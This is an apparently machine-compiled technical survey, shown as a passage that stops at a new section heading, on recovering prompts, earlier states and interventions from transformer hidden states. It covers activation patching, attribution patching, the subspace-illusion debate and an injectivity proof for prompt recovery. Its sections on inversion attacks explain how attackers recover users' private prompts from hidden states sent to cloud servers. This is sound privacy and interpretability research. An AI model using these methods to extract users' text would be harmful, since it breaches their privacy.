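# Recovering inputs and interventions from transformer hidden states: activation patching, inversion attacks and linear inversion of the residual stream

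## Hidden states, the residual stream and what one may want to recover

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The model computes these probabilities through many layers, and after each layer it has a vector, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. Researchers call this vector a hidden state or an activation. Inversion means computing backwards from a hidden state to recover the text, a hidden state in an earlier layer, or a change that somebody made while the model was running.

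Security researchers study inversion because hidden states now leave the machine that holds the text. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, describe services that run a model's early layers on the user's own device and send the resulting states to a cloud server, which runs the remaining layers. They also describe outside auditors who inspect internal states for signs of factual error or tampering. Interpretability researchers, who study how models arrive at their outputs, instead want to know what a state contains and what changing it does.

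### From a prompt to a prediction

A tokenizer splits the prompt "The cat sat on the" into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, often with the preceding space attached, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix has one row for each vocabulary entry. If the prompt makes five tokens, the five matching rows become the initial vectors, one for each token. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, each row has 4,096 numbers, the vocabulary has more than 120,000 entries, and 32 layers follow the embedding. Some models, such as GPT-2, also add a vector that encodes each token's position.

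Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For the last token, "the", an attention head computes a query vector from that token's state and a key vector from the state of each token so far. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each token's state by another learned matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results. A head that puts most of its weight on "cat" copies something about the cat into the state at "the". Several heads run in parallel, and the layer sums their outputs. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the state at "cat" depends only on "The" and "cat". Many inversion methods exploit this.

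The second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes every entry of the result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. Neither part replaces the state. The layer adds both outputs to it:

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(l) is the hidden state at one position after layer l, and the MLP takes the sum of the first two terms as its input. The sequence of states at one position is the residual stream. Because each layer applies this update, the last state is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added. For the Llama model above, that sum has 65 vectors: one embedding and two contributions from each of 32 layers.

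The equation leaves out normalisation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual form, LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned constants. Some models, such as Llama 2, use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Modern models normalise the input to each attention and MLP block, so the blocks work from a rescaled copy and the stream itself keeps its length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops normalisation from its notation because, for a fixed input, it comes close to a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Most of this can be folded into the neighbouring weights, leaving one scaling factor that changes with the input.

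After the last layer, the model normalises the state at "the" and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each vocabulary token. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and "mat" may be near the top. Despite its name, the unembedding does not undo the embedding, so multiplying an early state by it is not a way to read off the input token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model with no layers, only an embedding followed by an unembedding, does best by predicting which token tends to come next, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

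### Why an additive stream is not a linear computation

Elhage and colleagues also wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure", meaning that every layer reads from the stream through one linear projection and adds its output back through another, with nothing nonlinear acting on the stream in between. This does not make the whole computation linear. If it did, a single matrix would map early states to late ones, and its inverse, where one exists, would recover the early states.

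The residual stream is linear only in a limited sense, as John Hewitt explains in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. A late state is a linear combination of the layers' contributions, with every weight equal to one, but each contribution is a nonlinear function of the stream below it. If someone adds a vector v to the state after layer q, the contributions up to layer q stay the same. Every later one changes, because the MLPs and normalisation steps respond nonlinearly to the new input, and attention at later layers also draws on other positions. The late state therefore does not simply shift by v or by any simple function of v. Hewitt adds that a network with no residual connections is "linear" in the same sense, with weight one on the latest layer's output and zero on all the others, so little follows from this property.

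Even a layer acting on a single number can lose information about its input. Suppose attention contributes nothing and the MLP outputs max(0, −2h). The update is additive, as above, but the new state h + max(0, −2h) is the absolute value of h. The states 1 and −1 both become 1, so no method, linear or otherwise, can tell from the new state which one came before. An intervention can also leave no trace. Adding 2 to the state −1 leaves the new state at 1, whereas adding 2 to the state 1 raises the new state from 1 to 3.

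Real layers need not behave this badly, and Hewitt grants that adding vectors to the stream often changes a model's behaviour in useful and fairly predictable ways. Residual connections may well make such well-behaved functions easier to learn. But Hewitt stresses that this is an experimental finding, which has to be shown for each method, and that the architecture does not guarantee it. The architecture's only guaranteed linear step is the final one, from the last normalised state to the logits. McCormick, in the transformer tutorial *Patterns and Messages*, judges normalisation too minor to invalidate the additive view of the stream. That may be fair for listing what the layers contributed, but it is riskier for inversion, where the size of an earlier state is part of what one is trying to recover.

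Some recent models depart from the additive form. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large language models, describes a residual stream several times the usual width, in which a learned matrix mixes the parallel copies at each layer, so the old state no longer passes through unchanged. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), a study of this design, notes that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. The methods and results below concern single-stream models unless stated otherwise.

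### Three inverse problems

Recovering the prompt is the easiest of these problems to state. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, collect the last-layer states of a T-token prompt into a matrix with T rows and try to recover the tokens from it. Their attacker has the model's weights, tokenizer and embedding matrix, but knows nothing about the text except its length, which equals the number of rows. Having every row makes the search much smaller. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first row depends on the first token alone, and the attacker can identify that token before moving on to the next. With a vocabulary of 120,000, a five-token prompt then takes at most 600,000 trials. An attacker who sees only the final row and searches by trying whole prompts may need up to about 2.5 × 10^25. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues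 (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under stated conditions the final row alone almost surely determines the prompt, but their recovery algorithm still uses the states at all positions of one layer.

Dong and colleagues call an attacker who has the model's weights white-box and one who lacks them black-box. Their black-box attacker still sees the victim's hidden states, and can also run their own texts through the model and record the resulting states to train a decoder. Other researchers use "black-box" for someone who can only type prompts and read replies. Such a person has no hidden states to invert, so this report uses the term as Dong and colleagues do.

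Recovering an earlier state from a later one is a different kind of problem from recovering the prompt. Prompts form a finite set, and a theorem that no two of them produce the same hidden state does not rule out a layer mapping two arbitrary vectors to the same output, as the absolute-value layer does. The later state at one position also depends on earlier states at other positions, so an estimator given only one position has less information than the layer had. Someone who knows both the prompt and the weights can compute every unmodified earlier state exactly by running the model forward, without inverting anything.

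Inversion can still be useful when the prompt is known. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) traces a selected part of a later state back to what it corresponds to upstream. The method uses the network's derivatives at the known input to estimate one upstream state after another until it reaches the input embeddings. The result describes what the selected part of the state picks out from that input, and Shu does not present it as a reconstruction of the input. Success at this task is weak evidence that the same procedure would recover an unknown prompt.

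The remaining problem is to recover an intervention, which is a deliberate change to a hidden state during a run. An intervention may replace the state with one from another run, as in activation patching, or add a steering vector to it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) describes steering as adding λv at every token position, where v is a fixed direction and λ is its strength. The difficulty of recovering λv depends mostly on which states one can observe. If one has the states from both the modified run and an unmodified run on the same prompt, at the layer where the vector was added, subtraction gives λv exactly, though it cannot separate the strength from the length of v. If only a later layer is visible, the nonlinear layers in between have already transformed the difference between the two runs. Without an unmodified run, one has to judge from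 the modified state alone which part of it was added. Searching for a prompt that produces the same state will not identify that part, since Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt.

### Linear residual inversion

The simplest tool that one could bring to any of these problems is a single matrix. Linear residual inversion, as the term is used here, estimates an earlier state h(l) from a later state h(m) by

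estimate of h(l) = A h(m) + b

with one matrix A and an optional constant vector b. To recover a token, one then looks for the embedding closest to the estimate. To recover an intervention, one applies A to the difference between the modified and the unmodified state, and b cancels.

"Linear inversion of the residual stream" is not an established term. The nearest match is a preprint, *Contextual Residual Inversion in Transformer-Based Large Language Models*. Its abstract describes linear operators that partly reverse the residual stream and reports that operators trained on one cluster of prompts do worse on prompts with a different structure. Most of the relevant work uses other names, and it involves two different kinds of matrix. A fitted inverse is learned by regression over many prompts, and the same matrix maps later states to earlier ones for every prompt. A local inverse is derived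 from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives at one particular prompt, and maps small changes in the later state to small changes in the earlier one near that prompt only.

An absolute-value layer shows the difference between a local inverse and a fitted one. Near the state 1, the output changes in the same direction as the input, so the local inverse is multiplication by 1. Near −1, it changes in the opposite direction, so the local inverse is multiplication by −1. Both are exact for small changes, but choosing between them requires knowing the earlier state or the prompt that produced it. A fitted inverse doesn't need this information once trained. But if it is trained by least squares on equal numbers of 1s and −1s, it receives the same later state every time, so its best prediction is their average, 0.

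### Measures of success

Five measures recur in this literature.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token accuracy | Share of positions with the right token | Whether any whole prompt came out right |
| Exact match | Share of prompts with the right token at every position | Near misses |
| Token F1 | Harmonic mean of two shares: recovered tokens that occur in the true prompt, and true tokens that occur in the recovered one | Word order |
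| Cosine similarity | Dot product of estimate and target, divided by the product of their lengths | The length of the estimate |
| Relative error | Length of the error vector divided by the length of the target | Which part of the vector is wrong |

The choice of metric can change how successful an attack appears. If the true prompt is "the dog bit the man" and an attack returns "the man bit the dog", token F1 is 1, token accuracy is 0.6 and exact match is 0. Exact match also depends on prompt length. An attack that gets each token right 95% of the time, with independent errors, recovers about 60% of ten-token prompts exactly and fewer than 1% of hundred-token prompts.

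Cosine similarity and relative error compare vectors, so they can be used for earlier states and interventions. For example, Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses relative error to measure how well a linear system built for one input sequence reproduces the model's predicted output embedding. Either measure can mislead when the final goal is a token. Suppose the embedding of "cat" is (10, 1), the embedding of "dog" is (10, −1), and an inversion method returns (10, −0.5) when the true token is "cat". The result has a cosine similarity of 0.989 with "cat" and a relative error of about 15%, but its cosine similarity with "dog" is 0.999, so the nearest token is the wrong one. A method that ignored the hidden state and always returned (10, 0) would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with both embeddings.

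The large shared first coordinate causes this, so a high cosine means little unless it is compared with the score of a constant guess. Crowded embeddings also cause recovery errors in practice. In Słowikowski and Majewski's experiments on GPT-2, the tokens most often recovered incorrectly were common function words in dense regions of the embedding matrix, where a small error in the vector is enough to produce a neighbouring token instead.

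## Activation patching, or swapping hidden states to measure their effect

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. Interpretability researchers use it to find which parts of a model an answer depends on. Patching runs forwards from a state to an output, so it does not itself recover inputs or interventions. It is useful for inversion because the researcher knows exactly what each patch changed and can use patching to test whether a reconstructed state has the same effect as the original.

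### The procedure and its score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and saves its hidden states. The corrupted run uses a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in". The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but the researcher replaces the state at one place in the model with the state saved from that place in the clean run. The model then computes everything downstream as usual. If "Paris" becomes likely again, the copied state contains information that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. The researcher repeats the patched run for each layer and position of interest, or for each attention head or MLP. The two prompts should have the same number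 of tokens so that their positions correspond.

Zhang and Nanda measure the output by the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and normalise it:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch has closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. "Paris" is about 12 times as probable as "Rome" in the patched run, since e^2.5 is about 12. The score falls below 0 when a patch pushes the output the wrong way and rises above 1 when it overshoots the clean run. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules in a prompt, pairs this score with a count of flipped answers. A flip counts only if the two candidate answers still hold at least 30% of the probability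 between them, which excludes patches that merely disrupt the output.

The choice of prompts determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original prompt locates those that deal with language. Patching can't detect a component that behaves the same way on both prompts, however much the answer depends on it.

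The score also depends on which positions are patched. If the researcher replaces the states at every position after some layer, the later layers receive only patched states and the score is exactly 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call such a set of states a complete cut. A single position is usually only a partial cut, because later layers can still use corrupted states at other positions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports patching experiments on three models that had to complete a passive sentence with the subject of an active one. Patching was effective at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

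### Sufficiency and necessity

Denoising copies clean states into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted states into a clean run to test whether the clean states are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give different results, and illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there.

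Suppose we now replace both words with random ones and denoise. Restoring the head's output alone doesn't bring back "Prize", because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output does, so denoising finds only the neuron. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both embeddings, since corrupting any one of them breaks the behaviour. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, denoising finds both but noising finds neither.

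The neuron's success also shows why a high denoising score is weak evidence of where a computation happened. A clean late state already contains the results of all the clean steps before it. Restoring the state at the last position after the last layer always gives a score of 1.

### From causal mediation to path patching

The method grew out of causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020 in a study of gender bias. The total effect is the change in output when the input changes. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays the same but the intermediate variable, such as one hidden state, takes the value it would have had under the changed input.

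In 2020, Geiger and colleagues arrived at the same operation while asking whether a network implements a given algorithm, and they called it an interchange intervention. The researcher writes a simple causal model of the task, pairs each of its variables with some of the network's activations, and swaps the values of both between two inputs. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts.

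The best-known application is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They used it to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and then restored one clean state at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state after layer 15 at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points.

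Meng and colleagues also patched the MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They then held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values and restored the hidden states again. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up the fact and that attention later carries it to the end of the prompt.

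Freezing some components to isolate a route is close to path patching, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) credits to Wang and colleagues and to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, whereas path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from another. This is easy to do because the residual stream is additive. The researcher takes the sum that the receiving component reads and replaces the sender's contribution with its value on the other prompt. Path patching can distinguish a component that affects the output directly from one that works only through an intermediary.

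Much of the evidence about patching's weaknesses comes from a task called indirect object identification. The model must complete a sentence like "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed some milk to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, does this. In their account, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last position, which steers attention away from the repeated name. Name mover heads in later layers then attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

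### Attribution patching

Patching each state separately takes one run per state, which becomes slow in a large model. Attribution patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda list among the fast approximations, estimates all the effects at once. Write M(h) for the output measure as a function of one hidden state h in the corrupted run, with everything else about the prompt fixed. Patching moves the state from h_corrupted to h_clean. The first-order Taylor approximation of the effect is

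M(h_clean) − M(h_corrupted) ≈ (h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∇M(h_corrupted)

where ∇M, the gradient, lists the derivative of M with respect to each entry of the state. If the states differ by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 3), the estimated effect is 1 − 3 = −2. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every state in the corrupted run. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore replace thousands of patched runs.

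The approximation fails when the gradient changes between the two states. For example, patching the input of the absolute-value layer from the previous section from −1 to 1 leaves the output at 1, so the true effect is 0. But the gradient at −1 is −1 and the states differ by 2, so attribution patching predicts −2. It can also miss a real effect. Moving a ReLU unit's input from −1 to 3 raises its output by 3, but the gradient at −1 is 0, so the predicted effect is 0. The same error can occur in an attention head that puts nearly all its weight on one token. Small changes to the head's scores hardly alter the weights, so the gradient is close to 0, but replacing the query could move all the weight to other tokens.

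Tanyel and Ayvaz use the gradient halfway between the two states in their first-order analysis. For smooth functions, this cancels the second-order error. In the ReLU example, the midpoint is 1, the gradient there is 1, and the estimate is 4, much closer to the true value of 3. But a midpoint gradient needs a separate run for each patched site, which loses most of attribution patching's speed advantage. Attribution patching can sensibly be used to shortlist states for full activation patching.

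### Sensitivity to corruption and metric

The results of exact patching can also depend on choices that researchers often treat as details. Using 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda compared the effects of corrupting the subject with noise, as Meng and colleagues did, and replacing it with another subject of the same kind. When they patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL five layers at a time, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while replacing the subject produced hardly any peak. Depending on how many layers they patched at once, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

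Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that noise puts the model in states that do not occur in ordinary use. In the indirect object task, name mover heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a token replacement, the pattern is the same with the names' roles exchanged. After noise, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads fully recovered the normalised logit difference under replacement (1.04) but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave sharper peaks than noise. They recommend replacement wherever suitable tokens exist.

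Activation patching can miss a component entirely because of the metric used. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name. In one experiment, corruption had already reduced that name's probability to 0.03, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most 0.03, too little to stand out from the other heads. Logit difference has no such lower bound, and the head was detected when that metric was used.

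Patching several layers together also inflates the measured effect. When inputs were corrupted with noise and effects were measured by probability, patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Meng and colleagues had patched MLPs in such windows. The inflation doesn't undermine their finding that the middle layers matter jointly, but it weakens the support for claims about any particular layer.

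### Compensation by later components

Noising and ablation, which removes a component's output, can make an important component look unimportant. When a researcher disables a name mover head, backup heads that normally contribute little start copying the name instead. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, named this the Hydra effect and found that later components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 3 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.9.

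Compensation rarely hides a component completely, since the remaining 30% of its effect is often still visible, and denoising can reveal components that substitute for each other. But because of compensation, a measured effect reflects how the whole downstream network responds to the change, and so does any later state that one might use to infer what was changed.

### The subspace illusion

A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and a researcher may want to patch only the part that encodes one feature. For a direction v of length one, this means

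h_patched = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

which copies the source's value along v and keeps everything else. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, finds such directions by training: it adjusts v until the patched model gives the desired answers.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a direction can pass this test even if the model doesn't use it. Its toy network turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1. The output is therefore x, and comes entirely from the third value. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

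With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction that weights the first two values equally, changes the base's hidden values to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though the patch did not change the third value. The patch used the difference in the first value, which the output ignores, to activate the second, which is normally zero.

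They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP to carry the order of the two names. According to Wang and colleagues, this layer contributes little to the task. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100%, the two names have equal logits.

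| What they patched, at the last token | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores | 13.5% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% |
| Whole residual state after layer 8 | 123.6% |

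Removing the ignored part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole activation has no useful effect. The residual-stream direction keeps its effect and has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Makelov and colleagues argue that residual-stream patches are safer in general, because every update to a position passes through that position's residual stream and no earlier component can bypass the patch.

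Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components share the signal, so a component that moves the logits halfway matters even if it never changes the answer by itself.

Wu and colleagues also apply the test to the toy network's third value, the route that everyone accepts as genuine. Removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output cuts the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so by this test the genuine route would also count as an illusion. But the output drops only because the shortened vector isn't rescaled. Rescaling it to length one, as the patching formula requires, brings the output back to 5. The illusory direction would pass the rescaled test too,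 because the toy network has one output and so only one direction that affects it. The example is too small to settle the dispute, and the GPT-2 measurements are better evidence.

Patching part of a state can create a state that no input produces. The toy network's natural states all have the form (x, 0, x), so no input produces (3, 2, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines hidden pathways as parts of a network that are inactive on natural states but influence behaviour under an intervention. It also distinguishes between harmless and harmful departures from natural states. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) argues that subspaces chosen for their statistical independence avoid this problem, because values from different prompts can combine more freely.

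Tanyel and Ayvaz show that working in the residual stream is not enough. They prove that, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of patching the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an opposite effect. In the toy network, the illusory direction contributes +4, the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4, and the third value contributes +4, which gives the correct total of 4. On one sentiment task in a small Qwen model, a trained direction in the last residual state moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state. Training the direction to match the whole-state effect removed most of the excess across fourteen models. A trained direction should therefore be compared with a whole-state patch at the same place, and a larger effect is not evidence of a better direction. By that standard, even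 Makelov and colleagues' successful residual direction overshoots a little, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole state.

### Carrying a computation into another prompt

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tests whether an activation carries a computation that works in a different prompt. The experiments cover attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as arithmetic, comparison and clock times. For each model and task, Quirke looked for heads whose removal made the answers worse, checked that a linear classifier could read the task from their outputs, and restored the outputs to see whether the answers recovered. Quirke then moved the outputs into a prompt for a different operation.

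One head in Qwen2.5-7B did well until that step. Restoring its output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Moving its output from a time-addition prompt to a time-subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control that involved no change of operation raised it by 1.338, so the head had moved general context rather than addition. None of the eight heads or groups of heads that repaired the prompt in this way transferred an operation cleanly. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and Quirke does not claim that transferable states are absent elsewhere.

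*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested Gemma 2-2B on patterns over arbitrary words, such as repeating the first word in third place. Each prompt gave examples of a pattern, and the model had to complete a new example. Accuracy was 17% after one example and 99% after ten. Copying attention-head outputs from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts raised accuracy to 88%. Copying them into prompts with no examples raised it from 1% to 56%, and the model completed the same prompt according to whichever of two rules the source prompt had used.

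Wessel's prompts either contained no rule or illustrated the same rule as the source, while Quirke's asked for a different operation, so the copied activation had to override an instruction. That difference in prompts is a plausible explanation but not an established one, because the models and tasks also differ. It is consistent with one of Quirke's controls, in which a task vector averaged from examples raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt named the opposite task. Either way, the effect of a copied state depends on the prompt that receives it, so a patch that fails in one prompt may still have carried the information.

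### What patching offers inversion

Activation patching does not by itself recover an unknown prompt or hidden state. The researcher chooses both prompts, copies a hidden state recorded in an earlier forward pass, and measures how the output changes. One could patch in candidate states until the output matched a target, but the inversion would then come from the search, with patching used only to test each candidate.

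Activation patching supplies test cases with known answers for recovery methods. A researcher who replaces h_base with h_source at some layer knows that the intervention is exactly h_source − h_base. The researcher can then let the model continue running, give a recovery method only the later states, and compute the relative error of its estimate. Steering vectors also provide known interventions, but each is one fixed direction, whereas patches between many pairs of prompts vary in direction and size as natural states do. A patch can serve as a test case even if it doesn't change the model's answer or transfer a computation. Patches that change the output very little are worth including, because without them a method that only works on interventions with obvious effects would look better than it is.

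Patching can also test an inversion method's estimate of an earlier clean state. The researcher inserts the estimate into the corrupted run and compares its score with that of the true state. If the true state scores 0.75 and the estimate 0.60, the estimate has 80% of the true state's effect. Inserting the estimate into the clean run would be a weaker test, because clean states at other positions could make up for its errors.

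*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a test is worth running alongside a comparison of vectors. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, are usually trained on the full state at each layer. ReSAE first predicts a later layer's state from an earlier layer's with a fitted linear map plus a constant, then trains the autoencoder only on what the prediction misses. It rebuilds the full state by adding the autoencoder's output to the prediction. The same evaluation would suit a fitted inverse, although ReSAE's map runs from earlier to later layers.

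A test on the language model Pythia-1.4B compared ReSAE with ordinary autoencoders by replacing the states at four layers with reconstructions. The ordinary autoencoders recovered more of the states' variance at every dictionary budget, 82% to 90% against 78% to 86% for ReSAE. But when each autoencoder received clean states as input, ReSAE preserved the model's predictions better at every budget, as measured by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the true next token (lower is better). Cross-entropy was 2.260 for the unmodified model and 2.398 for ReSAE at its largest budget, 320 directions per state.

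ReSAE's advantage shrinks when later autoencoders receive states that earlier reconstructions have already altered. In this setting, ordinary autoencoders do better on Pythia at small budgets, and ReSAE overtakes them at 160 directions. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, ReSAE does better with both altered and clean inputs. With altered inputs, it raises cross-entropy by 0.74 to 1.09, against 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary autoencoders. With clean inputs, ReSAE raises it by only 0.03 to 0.06, so most of the increase arises when altered states pass from one reconstruction to the next.

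Matching the model's original output does not prove that a reconstruction is correct either. If an absolute-value layer follows, a reconstruction with the wrong sign would produce the same output. Real residual streams may hide fewer errors, since Makelov and colleagues found no direction in GPT-2 small's stream after layer 8 that leaves all later components unaffected. But a narrow metric, such as the logit difference between two names, misses any error that doesn't change that difference. An inversion method that aims to recover the state itself also needs low vector error.

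## Whether a hidden state determines the prompt, and exact recovery by search

If two prompts produce the same hidden state, no method can tell from that state which prompt was the input. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state, even though models can have dozens of nonlinear layers and a nonlinear layer can map different vectors to the same output, as an absolute-value layer does. They also present SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's hidden states at every position.

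### The injectivity theorem

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Here, the inputs are all prompts of up to K tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the output is the last-layer state at a prompt's last token, the only position that draws on the whole prompt. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, which use the one-directional attention described earlier. Suppose a developer draws the initial parameters from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and then takes any finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, no two different prompts have the same last-token state.

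Some parameter settings are exceptions. For example, if two vocabulary entries have identical embeddings, swapping one for the other doesn't change any hidden state. But these settings have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all parameter settings. A randomly drawn setting has probability zero of being one of them, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 1/2.

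The proof starts from two fixed prompts, s and s′. Write θ for the model's parameters and r(s; θ) for the last-token state, and let

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly when D(θ) = 0. D is real-analytic, meaning it equals a convergent power series around every point. Matrix products, softmax, LayerNorm and smooth activation functions such as GELU all have this property, and combining them preserves it. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero.

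A model with a single parameter θ shows why the theorem requires real-analytic functions. Two hidden states given by θ and θ² are equal only at θ = 0 and θ = 1, but states given by ReLU(θ) and ReLU(2θ) are equal for every negative θ, which is half of all possible values. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero and so is not real-analytic.

D is not zero everywhere if at least one θ separates the two prompts. If they end in different tokens, we can set all attention and MLP weights to zero, so that the layers pass the embeddings through unchanged, and give those two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts have different lengths, we can give their last positions different position vectors. If they differ only at earlier positions, we can set one attention head so that the last position puts almost all its attention weight on the first mismatch and copies information from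 it. Each pair of prompts therefore collides only on a set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of their collision sets also has measure zero.

The step for prompts of different lengths relies on learned position vectors, which GPT-2 has. Models such as Llama instead encode position only in the attention scores. In these models, a prompt that repeats one token has the same last state at every length and for every θ, because a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. Llama normally puts a special start token before the prompt, which removes this exact collision.

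Gradient descent could still invalidate the result by moving a large set of starting points onto the collision set. Suppose the one-parameter model with states θ and θ² has the loss θ²/2. Its gradient is θ, so a step of size η takes θ to (1 − η)θ. With η = 1/2, only the starting points 0 and 2 land on a collision. With η = 1, every starting point lands on 0, so the two prompts always collide.

The proof therefore has to show that a step does not flatten parameter space like this. This holds if the matrix of the step's derivatives has a nonzero determinant almost everywhere. The determinant is real-analytic, so if it is nonzero at one point, it is nonzero almost everywhere. At θ = 0 it equals (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where d is the width of the hidden state and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the training target. Both η and ‖w‖ are below 1, so the determinant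 is positive. The same argument works for each step, including steps computed on random batches of data.

### Why many-to-one layers need not merge prompts

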